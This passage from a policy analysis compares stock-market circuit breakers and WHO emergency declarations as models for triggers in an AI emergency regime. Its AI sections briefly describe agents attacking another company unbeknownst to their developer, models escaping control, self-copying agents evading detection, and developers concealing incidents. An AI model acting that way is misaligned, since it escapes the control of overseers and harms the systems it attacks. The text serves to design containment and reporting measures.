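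Chen and colleagues define the magnet effect as the amount by which a circuit breaker raises the probability that the price will hit the threshold within a given period, such as the next 10 minutes. The effect is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price approaches it. It vanishes at the very end, when the price would reach that level even without the circuit breaker.

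So records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often it will halt trading. This is a problem for the American exchanges, which kept their 7 percent trigger partly because the S&P 500 had fallen that far on only 16 days since 1962. Most of those years came before the 7 percent trigger was introduced in 2012, and there was no circuit breaker at all until 1988.

The model has limits as a guide to real markets. It contains no panic and no shortage of information, so a halt has few problems to fix, and the model is meant mainly to measure the costs. Its market stays shut for the rest of the day, whereas most American halts last 15 minutes. The result also depends on assuming that the stock could lose almost all its value while the market is closed. In a version that limited the possible loss, the circuit breaker raised prices and reduced volatility when optimists had 90 percent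 of the wealth, as they do in the main example. The original result still held when they had 30 or 60 percent.

The published paper also tests the model on trades in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market neared a threshold, prices became more volatile, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. The rise in volatility accelerated close to the threshold. These findings fit the model, but a market nears the threshold only after a steep fall, and markets tend to be volatile after steep falls even without a circuit breaker.

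### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5 percent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 percent would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5 percent by 1:12 p.m., and trading halted. It resumed at 1:27, and the market closed at 1:33, when the fall reached 7 percent. On 7 January the halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the market opened. The fall reached 7 percent at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. That evening the regulator suspended the rule, after four trading days. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a Bank of Finland bulletin, reported that week that the regulator said the circuit breaker had amplified volatility.

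The rival explanation is that the thresholds were too tight for such a volatile market. BOFIT noted that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and a survey of manufacturers had been weak, though not surprisingly so.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, tried to separate the effect of the rule from the general turmoil. They compared minute-by-minute data on stock index futures from the four days under the rule with data from the previous ten trading days. Sudden price jumps occurred in 1.6 percent of minutes under the rule, up from about 0.5 percent, and were more than twice as large on average. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the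 5 percent threshold. In a control period without the rule, when the index fell far enough that the rule would have triggered a halt, the distance to that level had no significant effect on the likelihood of jumps.

Other measures showed no magnet effect. Near the threshold, prices were no more likely to fall from one minute to the next, and ordinary volatility was stable. The finding about jumps rests on only ten jumps in the main futures contract. The study also excludes all data from after each 15-minute halt, because the halt could have distorted it. The test therefore cannot explain the most striking part of the episode, the market's fall from 5 percent down to 7 percent down in a few minutes.

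The tight thresholds probably explain why the market halted at all, since falls of 5 percent had been common a few months earlier. They explain the speed of the second fall less well. When trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so anyone who wanted to get out had a strong reason to sell immediately. New York's two halts of October 1997 may have followed the same pattern. The two explanations are compatible, and tight thresholds make a magnet effect more important, because it matters only if prices often come near the threshold.

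### Tests in the laboratory and in March 2020

Experimenters can run the same artificial market under different rules, whereas nobody can rerun a real crash without its circuit breaker. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) set up nine markets with eight traders each, most of them master's students, who traded certificates for real money. In three markets, a large price movement could end trading for the rest of a three-minute period. In another three, it could stop trading for 30 seconds, and the remaining three had no halts. In some periods, two of the traders knew more than the others about future dividends.

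The rules did not affect how far prices strayed from the certificates' underlying value. That gap depended mainly on how unevenly information was spread. But people traded faster when the market might close, and not when it might only pause for 30 seconds. This suggests that traders rush because they fear being shut out, and that a short halt with a known end gives them less reason to. However, the experimenters drew a card to decide whether a large movement would trigger a halt, so traders could not tell exactly when one would come. A fixed threshold might have produced a stronger reaction.

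*Dynamic runs and circuit breakers* (Magnani and Munro, 2020) reports a later experiment in which traders had a reason to panic, because they feared they would soon need cash. News about the true state of the market arrived over time. When that news was reliable, halts could leave traders better off by giving them time to learn that a panic was unjustified. Halts could make traders' behaviour worse if the news was poor.

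The four American halts of March 2020 were the first real test of the 7 percent trigger. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect, noting that the index fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.18 percent on 16 March without reaching 13. These near misses show that the market does not always fall to a threshold once it gets close, but they do not show whether traders sold faster on the days when it reached one. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 percent trigger, which has never been hit. The laboratory results suggest that this trigger is the most likely to cause a rush to sell, because it closes the market for the day.

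*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a World Federation of Exchanges study, used detailed records of trades and quotes to examine traders' behavior more directly. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rushing to trade. The federation represents exchanges, which have an interest in the result, but the finding is still better evidence than the near misses.

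Even so, three of the four halts could hardly have revealed a magnet effect. Connault (2020), writing for the stock exchange IEX, showed that a large fund tracking the S&P 500 was down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m. on 9 March, 20 minutes before regular trading began. The official index did not show this fall until 9:34, because it uses the previous day's price for any share that has not yet traded. Traders could not have rushed towards the threshold in those minutes, because prices had already passed it. The halts of 12 and 16 March also came within minutes of the opening, after steep overnight falls in futures.

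That leaves 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before the halt at 12:56 p.m. According to the MWCB Working Group's data, for most types of security, traders shortly before the halt were offering to buy or sell about as many shares at the best prices as in January, when markets were calm. There was therefore little sign of panic, but the evidence comes from only one afternoon.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined a much larger sample of 3,271 interruptions on two major European trading venues and found no magnet effect. These interruptions are short, though, so traders may not mind them much.

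The evidence suggests that a magnet effect is possible but far from inevitable. It is most plausible when a halt would be long, its threshold is close to normal price movements, and a harsher measure follows soon after a mild one. China's rule had all three features.

### Governments that expect a travel ban

Under the health regulations, WHO depends heavily on governments to report outbreaks. A government that reports one may lose tourists and exports within days, while most of the benefit of an early warning goes to other countries. If it waits, the outbreak might fade unnoticed.

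SARS is the usual example of delayed reporting. The first cases appeared in Guangdong in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, after WHO had asked about rumours. Fear of economic damage, official secrecy about infectious disease and local officials' reluctance to give their superiors bad news may each have contributed, but the timing alone cannot show which mattered most.

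The penalty is clearer in South Africa's case. In November 2021 its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and promptly announced it. Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained that it was being punished for its scientific skill. But South Africa had reported the variant even though Britain had banned its flights over an earlier variant less than a year before, so the expectation of a ban evidently does not always keep a government silent.

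Governments have an obvious incentive to delay reporting an outbreak, but it is hard to say how often that incentive causes delay. Governments rarely admit to hiding an outbreak, and one that stays hidden never enters the record. Late reports can also result from poor laboratories. The evidence that the incentive causes delay comes mostly from individual cases with several possible causes.

The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations tried to reduce governments' incentive to stay silent about outbreaks. WHO may now act on information from other sources, such as doctors or news reports, and ask the government to verify it. This helps only if someone outside the government can detect the outbreak. WHO also cannot guarantee that countries reporting early will avoid travel bans, which several governments imposed again after the Ebola declaration of 2026.

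### Who would report an AI incident

AI has no equivalent of a share index, so a trigger would probably depend on a developer's report. It would therefore be more like an outbreak notification than a trading halt, and more likely to come too late than too early.

A developer that reported a loss of control could expect to lose revenue and customers, and perhaps permission to run its best model, so it would be strongly tempted to wait a day and try to fix the problem quietly. It might also avoid looking too hard for incidents, because if the reporting deadline runs from the moment of discovery, a company with weak monitoring has fewer incidents to report. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that it was hiding anything, but a company that wanted to hide an incident could claim to have been just as slow to discover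 it.

Governments might be even more reluctant to report an escaped AI model than a disease outbreak. A report would expose a weakness in an industry that the US and China both treat as strategic, and other countries might respond by blocking the reporting country's cloud services, much as they ban flights after an outbreak. But a spreading AI system could also do serious damage at home, and a government that could not stop it alone would need help from abroad.

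Protecting developers that report incidents would reduce the temptation to conceal them. Regulators could impose much lower penalties on a developer that reports promptly than on one that conceals an incident, and limit the first halt to the systems involved. The protection should not cover the carelessness that caused the incident, or developers would have less reason to prevent one. Protection would also do little to persuade a company that expected to lose its main product for months, so reports from outsiders are important, as they are for WHO. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew what its agents had done, and regulators could require cloud companies to report suspicious activity by their customers.

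A magnet effect is still possible if the public can see a shutdown coming. Suppose a government isolates one data centre and has announced that it will restrict the national network if the problem spreads. Businesses would rush to move their data and software abroad, and the extra traffic could make it harder to spot an AI agent copying itself. This is speculation, but it is a reason to leave a wide gap between a mild measure and a drastic one, and to say in advance how long the mild one will last.

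The choice of trigger could also help. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, who helped develop the magnet-effect model, advises regulators to set thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and to look for direct signs that the market has stopped working, instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) presents a model in which a trigger based on volatility weakened the magnet effect. An AI trigger could likewise require evidence that an agent is copying itself in addition to a surge in traffic, since frightened customers could also cause a surge.

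Discretion is harder to judge. If an official decides when to order a halt, people cannot rush to act before a precise threshold is reached, and the official can ignore a surge caused only by people trying to get out before a halt. But a developer deciding whether to report an incident wants to know exactly what will follow, and may not report it if that depends on one person's judgement. The rules could address both concerns by fixing the consequences of a first report in advance, such as a 24-hour isolation of the affected machines, and leaving anything more drastic to an official.

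## The health regulations and triggers left to one official's judgement

The Director-General of WHO judges whether an outbreak meets the written criteria in the International Health Regulations for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The criteria do not require a set number of cases or deaths. Directors-General have made nine such declarations since 2009. The fastest came 12 days after the first alarm, and the slowest took almost a year.

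### From a local outbreak to a global alarm

A few diseases need no judgement at the start. As with smallpox, a government must report even one case of SARS, polio from a wild virus, or influenza of a type new to humans. For other worrying events, Annex 2 of the Regulations gives national officials four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
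- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. At first, WHO uses the notification mainly to check the facts and offer help, so an unnecessary one does little harm.

The test for a PHEIC is stricter. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, and experts can reasonably disagree about what is extraordinary.

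Article 12 sets out how the decision is supposed to go:

1. The Director-General assesses the evidence, including the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with travel and trade.
2. If the event looks like a PHEIC, the Director-General consults the government of the affected country.
3. If they agree, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency.
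4. The Director-General makes the final decision and issues temporary recommendations.

The affected government can therefore delay a declaration but not veto it. It can put its case to the committee, which should include at least one expert nominated by that government, but it cannot postpone the meeting. The Director-General chooses the members and does not have to follow their advice. The Regulations now require the Director-General to tell states who the members are. WHO kept their names secret during the swine flu pandemic.

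Temporary recommendations can include isolating patients, tracing their contacts and screening travellers. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

The deadlines suit diseases better than software, since the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in one day. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and 24 more to notify WHO, and the consultation can take another 48. Five days could therefore pass before the committee met, without anyone missing a deadline.

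### How the power came out of SARS

The 2005 revision of the Regulations gave WHO the mandate it had lacked during SARS. Völkerrechtsblog explains that the previous version covered only a short list of named diseases. By 2003 these were cholera, plague and yellow fever, so no government had a duty under the Regulations to report SARS. The definition of a PHEIC has no such list, so it can cover a new disease.

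Serious negotiations to revise the Regulations began in the mid-1990s, before the SARS outbreak, and sped up after it, according to Habibi and colleagues. This supports Chatham House's argument for having draft texts ready, because the crisis sped up work that diplomats had already begun. Adoption still took two years after the outbreak, and the new Regulations came into force two years later, in June 2007.

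### Nine declarations

The table gives the time between the first alarm and each declaration.

| Outbreak | First alarm | Declaration | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu | 12 April 2009: Mexico reports a respiratory outbreak | 25 April 2009 | 13 |
| Polio | None, as the disease was long established | 5 May 2014 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014: WHO reports Ebola in Guinea | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
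| Zika | 30 October 2015: Brazil reports a rise in birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018: Congo announces an outbreak | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019: WHO learns of pneumonia cases in Wuhan | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022: Britain reports a case | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, second declaration | 23 November 2023: WHO reports unusual spread in Congo | 14 August 2024 | 265 |
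| Ebola, Bundibugyo virus | 5 May 2026: WHO hears of an unknown illness in Congo | 17 May 2026 | 12 |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The British mpox patient, for instance, had caught the disease in Nigeria and had no known link to the later outbreak. A long interval can also be justified, since an outbreak may not meet the criteria at first. The table leaves out alarms that never led to a declaration. WHO convened a committee ten times about MERS, a respiratory disease found mainly in the Middle East, but never declared an emergency.

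#### West African Ebola, 2014

Guinea's Ebola outbreak had spread to Liberia by the end of March 2014 and to Sierra Leone by May. In June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the outbreak was out of control. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa (2014-2015) IHR Emergency Committee*, the committee first met in August. The emergency declaration followed on 8 August. By then WHO had counted more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths.

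The committee advised a declaration as soon as it met, so the delay arose because Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, had not convened it earlier. Internal emails that the Associated Press later obtained show that officials worried in June that the affected countries might see a declaration as a hostile act. In 2015 an independent panel criticised the delay. More than 11,000 people eventually died, but nobody can say how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

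Douglas reports that in the next large Ebola outbreak, in eastern Congo, the committee itself advised against a declaration in June 2019, even though the virus had just killed two people in Uganda. The decision baffled some critics, but the acting chair argued that a declaration would bring little benefit and might provoke countries into closing their borders. According to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, the declaration came in July, after the committee's fourth meeting.

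#### COVID-19, 2020

The committee on COVID-19 met on 22 January 2020 and could not agree. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus asked it to continue the next day, but it remained almost evenly split. Several members thought it was too early and objected to having to choose between a full emergency and nothing. Tedros did not declare an emergency. When the committee met again on 30 January, nearly all its members were in favour, and he declared one that day.

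Confirmed cases in China had risen in that week from fewer than 600 to more than 7,700. An independent panel concluded in 2021 that a declaration could have been justified at the first meeting. It also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen even after the declaration. The week's delay probably did less harm than the month of waiting.

#### Mpox, 2022

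Mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, began spreading in 2022 in countries where it had been rare. In June, when WHO knew of about 3,000 cases, the committee advised against a declaration. It met again on 21 July and reached no consensus, with nine members against and six in favour. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency anyway, with more than 16,000 cases reported.

This was the first time a Director-General had gone ahead without the committee's support. It confirmed in practice that the committee only advises, as the Regulations already provided. But Tedros had followed the committee's advice in June and did not overrule it until a month later.

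An emergency committee can work quickly once it meets. According to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024*, the committee for the second mpox declaration first met on 14 August 2024, and Tedros declared the emergency the same day. As in 2014, most of the delay came before anyone had formally asked the experts.

### The declaration of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown and often fatal illness in Mongbwalu, in the Congolese province of Ituri, according to WHO AFRO's *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026). Four health workers had died within four days. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment. Congo announced an outbreak that day. Uganda confirmed two cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, both in people who had travelled from Congo.

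Tedros consulted the health ministers of both countries and declared a PHEIC on 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons under the three parts of the definition. Congo had only eight confirmed cases, but also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, and the two patients in Kampala had no apparent link to each other. Both facts suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the case counts showed. The virus had already crossed a border, and the countries would need help to find out how far it had spread.

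The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration. Tedros issued temporary recommendations on 22 May, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO had published advice with the declaration, so governments had guidance during the five days between the declaration and the recommendations.

#### How long the virus had spread

WHO officials estimated that the virus had circulated for "a couple months" before the laboratory identified it, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. The first confirmed death was on 20 April, and many people probably caught the virus at a single event in early May, possibly a funeral. Geneticists later estimated that the sampled viruses had a common ancestor in the first half of March, with a plausible range from early February into April. Three Red Cross volunteers who later died may have caught the virus from bodies they handled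 in late March, according to *Ebola Outbreak*, an advocacy group's timeline by Ahmad, Alexander and Miyasaki. The timeline also reports that more than 50 people died before WHO heard of the illness.

*WHO* (Anderson, 2026), an article for the news site Health Policy Watch, describes several causes of the delay. Ituri was at war. Early symptoms resembled those of malaria and typhoid, and samples had to travel 1,700 kilometres to Kinshasa. Most local tests were for the more common Zaire type of Ebola. Ahmad and colleagues report that samples from the city of Bunia tested negative for that type on 30 April, more than two weeks before the correct diagnosis.

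US Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that WHO had been slow to identify the outbreak. Tedros answered that WHO supports national authorities but does not replace them. Both may be right. The virus seems to have spread for seven or eight weeks before the alert, the laboratory diagnosis took ten days, and the decision to declare took two. Waiting for the committee would have added about two more days. Better tests in Bunia could have saved far more time than any change to the declaration procedure.

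#### Why nobody had done it before

Tedros said in remarks published by WHO (2026) that he acted before the committee met because the situation was urgent. He cited suspected cases, spread to cities, deaths among health workers, the movement of people and the lack of a vaccine. Urgency explains why he acted quickly, but not why no earlier Director-General had done the same, since the situation in West Africa was also urgent by June 2014.

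The option to declare an emergency before hearing the committee predates the 2024 amendments. From 2007, Article 12 required the Director-General to ask the committee about recommendations once the affected government agreed that there was an emergency. But the same article lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider before deciding. Earlier Directors-General could have read this as a duty to hear the committee first, and the committee's support also gave them some political protection. The May 2026 declaration mentions the other main considerations but not the committee's advice. The committee agreed two days later, which probably made any legal objection pointless.

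Circumstances also helped, because both governments accepted the declaration and Ebola in two countries is easier to recognise as extraordinary than a new pneumonia. Tedros had seen a committee hesitate in 2020 and had overruled another in 2022. Experience therefore seems the most likely explanation, though the evidence is one decision by one official. Like Ben Sliney in 2001, he had a power whose limits were unclear and used it without first asking others to confirm it. But in his case the Regulations had given the Director-General the final decision for 19 years.

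#### What the early alarm achieved

Congo's outbreak kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. In each of the previous eight weeks, health workers had reached between 79 and 84 percent of the people they needed to monitor, short of the 95 percent target. Fighting, poor transport and fear hindered their work.

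Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, none after mid-July. The declaration covered Uganda and Congo on the same day, so the difference between them must come largely from what each could do afterwards and how far the virus had already spread in Congo. An early declaration can bring in help, but Tedros could release only $3.9 million from WHO's emergency fund in the first days.

### The pandemic emergency level

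Habibi and colleagues trace the new level above the PHEIC to concern that WHO lacked the authority to declare a pandemic. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect under the Regulations. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
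- It exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General decides on this level by the same procedure. The level gives WHO no power to compel states. Its main legal effects may come through a separate pandemic agreement, for example on sharing virus samples and the benefits from them, but Habibi and colleagues consider these effects largely uncertain.

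Tedros found in May 2026 that the Ebola outbreak did not qualify, and the committee agreed. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) reports that he reached the same conclusion after the committee's August meeting. By late August the outbreak was the largest Ebola outbreak ever recorded in Congo, but WHO (2026) still rated the global risk as low. All but 21 of the 5,815 confirmed cases were in Congo. The first condition was the most likely obstacle, because the virus had not spread widely within several countries. On 18 November Tedros decided that the outbreak remained a PHEIC.

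The higher level therefore depends more on how widely a disease spreads than on how many people it kills, which is reasonable for a measure meant to coordinate many governments. An AI agreement that copied this approach would need to avoid treating a catastrophe in one country as a lesser emergency, particularly if copies of the AI system could reach other countries within hours.

While negotiating the 2024 amendments, states rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the PHEIC. It would have answered the complaint from January 2020 that the choice was all or nothing. Over 100 states had proposed or supported more than 300 amendments, and negotiators adopted a small fraction of them. Eleven states, including the US, Canada and Germany, rejected the package, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve it first. It is unclear what a pandemic emergency would mean for a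 state that has not accepted that alert level.

### Judgement compared with a number

Suppose WHO had to declare an emergency whenever an Ebola outbreak reached 50 confirmed cases. The number is arbitrary and chosen with hindsight, but it allows a rough comparison. The rule would have triggered declarations in April 2014 and August 2018, about four and eleven months before the actual ones. In 2026 the declaration would have come later than it did, because Congo had eight confirmed cases when Tedros acted and 51 by 20 May.

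The same rule would also have triggered unnecessary declarations that the Director-General avoided. Congo's 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak reached 56 confirmed cases and Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak reached 142, and both ended without a PHEIC. Each declaration might have led to travel bans and made the next government less willing to report an outbreak. It is debatable whether that would have been worse than the delays of 2014 and 2018, but for a disease as deadly as Ebola, a few false alarms seem better than late declarations.

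A numerical trigger works only if someone can count the cases. On 30 April 2026 the tests used in Bunia were for the wrong virus, so the number of confirmed cases was zero. An official can act on other evidence, such as unexplained deaths among nurses or a high share of positive samples, as Tedros did. But unconfirmed reports would make a poor automatic trigger. Between 18 May and 28 August, WHO investigated 76 possible signs of Ebola in 23 countries and territories, and 70 turned out to be something else.

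Fixed thresholds also have to suit a particular disease. Fifty cases would be alarming for Ebola but normal for influenza. In January 2020 nobody knew enough about the new coronavirus to choose a number. An official with broad criteria could still have acted, but the criteria did not make anyone do so. An official using judgement may also delay for fear of offending governments or harming trade. The Regulations permit some of these concerns to be considered, but none of them would delay an automatic rule.

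The best arrangement for health might combine a numerical trigger with the Director-General's judgement. Once the number was reached, the Director-General would have to convene the committee within a day. The Director-General could still declare an emergency earlier, or explain in public why none was needed. This would have addressed the failure of 2014, when nobody convened the experts, without forcing a declaration over every outbreak.

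### What an AI equivalent would need

An official would need a right to information before they could declare an AI emergency. When WHO asks a government to verify an outside report, the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply. The official would need a similar right to get answers from developers and cloud companies, probably within an hour or two.

The official would also need investigators who can recognise an unfamiliar problem. Identifying the virus took ten of the 12 days before the 2026 declaration. Software that searches for a known model's behaviour could fail as the tests in Bunia did if an agent had changed its code or was running on a different model.

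Consultation would be harder for an AI incident than for a disease, because a patient falls ill in one place, while an AI incident might involve a developer in one country, servers in ten and damage in thirty. If all of them counted as affected states, consulting them could take the official the whole first day. The agreement could limit prior consultation to the governments whose computers the official wants to isolate, and let a brief first measure begin while they talk.

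The order of events in May 2026 is a useful model for this. The official would decide first, and experts would review the decision within two days, or within hours if an AI agent was spreading quickly. The experts should already be on call and have declared their ties to AI companies. The official should have to publish the reasons afterwards, even for a decision not to act, but could leave out details that would help the AI system evade containment.

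A mild first level of alert would also help. Members of the 2020 committee might have agreed sooner if they could have chosen something less than a full emergency. For AI, the first level could be a warning to cloud companies to preserve their records and look for suspicious accounts, which would do little harm if it proved unnecessary. States have already refused such a level for disease, so AI negotiators should not assume it would be easy to agree on.

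Finally, the official would need enough independence to act against the wishes of a powerful government. The 2026 case gives little evidence of this, because Congo and Uganda both agreed to the declaration and needed help. An official overseeing AI would more likely have to declare an emergency over a system from the US or China, whose government might dispute that anything was wrong. A 48-hour limit on that dispute would be far too long for a fast-spreading agent, but the two countries might refuse a shorter one.

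## Whether states follow emergency advice that does not bind them

When WHO made its Ebola declaration on 17 May 2026, it advised that no country should close its borders. The next day, the United States barred many travellers from the region, and Jordan and Bahrain followed on 19 May. A state may lawfully go beyond such advice under certain conditions, but WHO cannot punish a state that ignores those conditions.

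### What Article 43 requires

WHO's temporary recommendations are only advice, but Article 43 of the health regulations sets binding conditions for going beyond them. A state needs scientific grounds for any extra measure, and the measure may not restrict travel and trade more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. The state must also inform WHO within 48 hours and give its reasons if the measure interferes significantly with international traffic, which generally means turning people or goods away or delaying them for more than a day (Resolve to Save Lives, *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, 2026).

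A state that bans travellers therefore ignores WHO's advice but does not necessarily break the law. It would break the law if, for example, monitoring travellers after arrival would have worked just as well. Experts can disagree about whether an alternative would have worked, and international lawyers published a consensus statement to clarify which measures Article 43 allows (Habibi et al., 2020).

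Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations, if WHO finds a state's measure unjustified, it may only ask the state to reconsider. Khabook goes further than the text in writing on Völkerrechtsblog that the state must revise or remove the measure. The 2024 amendments let the Director-General help states discuss a disputed measure, but not rule on it.

### How many states went beyond the advice

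In August 2014 WHO advised against general travel bans over Ebola in West Africa. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, counted how many states followed that advice. In March and April 2015 they searched government websites, then travel and news sites, for all 196 parties to the regulations, and emailed embassies when information was missing or contradictory. They found usable data for 187 states.

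Fifty-eight states (31 percent) exceeded or disregarded the advice. Of these, 43 refused entry to foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola. The remaining 15 imposed other substantial restrictions: eight demanded a medical certificate, six quarantined travellers and one excluded citizens of the affected countries.

The other 129 states followed the central part of the advice, although it was not binding. Rhymer and Speare counted leniently, because they did not treat screening travellers on arrival as a departure from the advice on its own, even though WHO had not recommended it. Of the 144 states that admitted travellers, 85 screened them.

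Entry bans were common in the Americas (15 of 35 states) and Africa (18 of the 44 with data), but in Europe only Romania had one. Bans varied less by income than by region. About a third of lower-middle-income countries had one, compared with roughly a fifth in each other income group. Nine of the bans in the Americas came from Caribbean island countries, which may have feared that a single case would overwhelm their hospitals or drive away tourists. But Canada and Australia, which had much less reason to worry about their hospitals, also had bans. These are simple counts, so they cannot separate the effect of region from that of health systems or dependence on tourism.

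The study also covers only one point in time, seven months after the declaration, so it would miss a ban that a government had already lifted. For about a third of states, the information came from travel sites, news reports or emails.

Some of the extra measures gave little protection. Afghanistan required a doctor's certificate that a traveller was free of Ebola, but symptoms can take 21 days to appear, and a test can stay negative until the third day of symptoms.

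States seem to have disregarded the advice much more widely during COVID-19. Forman and Habibi conclude in *Towards Reimagining IHR Article 43 Travel Restrictions* that almost all governments failed to respect WHO's recommendations and often did not justify their restrictions adequately. This is a legal assessment, so we cannot compare it directly with the 31 percent for Ebola. But a difference of this kind is plausible, because Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are already ill, whereas COVID-19 spread through the air and soon reached almost every country. If fear explains the difference, states are least likely to follow advice in the largest emergencies.

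### What governments did in 2026

WHO argued for keeping borders open because closures push people towards unmonitored crossings, damage local economies and make it harder to supply the response. It also said that such measures "have no basis in science". In its formal recommendations of 22 May, WHO was milder and said only that it did not recommend suspending flights or denying entry.

The table draws mainly on Reuters' *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* (2026).

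| Government | Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 May | Bars most non-citizens who have been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the past 21 days |
| Jordan | 19 May | Suspends entry for travellers from Congo and Uganda |
| Bahrain | 19 May | Suspends entry for foreign travellers from the same three countries as the US, for 30 days |
| European Union | 22 May | Its Health Security Committee finds even entry screening unnecessary |
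| Canada | 27 May | Bars residents of the three countries for 90 days |
| Thailand | 27 May | Quarantines travellers from Congo and Uganda for at least 21 days |

On 9 June the US urged European countries to impose their own restrictions, because the football World Cup was about to start. A European Commission spokesperson replied that there was no evidence that extra border measures were needed.

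Uganda both faced travel restrictions and imposed them. Tedros said in June that countries restricting travel from Uganda should reconsider because it was reporting its cases openly, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). But Uganda had closed its own border with Congo, and Tedros asked it to reconsider that too, The Jerusalem Post reported. In October, Uganda also barred people who had been in Congo from transiting through the country. Two such travellers had tested positive after reaching Kenya and Nigeria, according to Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026).

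Kenya reported its first imported case on 6 October and had nine in all, with no new ones after 19 October. Saudi Arabia restricted travellers from Kenya anyway. According to Xinhua's *Le CDC Afrique appelle à éviter les restrictions unilatérales de voyage* (2026), Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, complained that such bans discourage countries from reporting outbreaks honestly.

The restrictions also affected airlines from countries that had not imposed any. KLM, the Dutch airline, cancelled its flights to Entebbe, Uganda's main airport, because some countries' entry rules applied to crew who had recently been there. Brussels Airlines kept flying but had to change its rosters because the US would refuse entry to crew who had been in Congo or Uganda in the previous 21 days. One government's entry rule can disrupt a service that another government allows.

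### Washington's defence

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) explained its reasoning in its *Amended Order Under Sections 362 & 365*. An infected traveller can feel well for up to 21 days, so airport screening will miss some cases. Many travellers also change planes in hubs such as Addis Ababa, Doha or Istanbul, which makes it harder to tell where they started. With fewer arrivals to monitor, health officials could concentrate on returning citizens. CDC also wanted 30 days to assess the risk.

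Critics told ABC News that broad travel bans can backfire, for instance by deterring health workers from going to the outbreak. The US health department said it was "completely wrong and misguided" to suggest that its measures were inconsistent with good public health practice (Cobern, 2026, *Why travel restrictions may have unintended consequences*).

The argument about incubation is sound, and WHO's claim that such measures have no scientific basis is too strong, because a ban can keep out a case that screening would miss. But the order let in US citizens, who can carry the virus as easily as anyone else. CDC also acknowledged that infected people do not spread the virus until they have symptoms. It is therefore plausible that monitoring travellers after arrival would have worked nearly as well, which is the comparison Article 43 calls for.

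The US later made the rules more consistent by making them stricter. The first version exempted permanent residents, according to CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*, but the amended order of 22 May did not. On 13 July the US stopped its own citizens in Congo from flying home until they had spent 21 days in a third country, which gave American health workers another reason not to volunteer.

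At the end of October, CDC's *Information for Travelers Returning from Ebola-Affected Areas* still described the overall risk to the American public as low. Yet the United States barred most non-citizens who had recently been in Uganda, even though Uganda's outbreak had officially ended on 27 August. The United States had some reason for caution because infected travellers had passed through Uganda, but they had come from Congo, and a rule about Congo already covered them.

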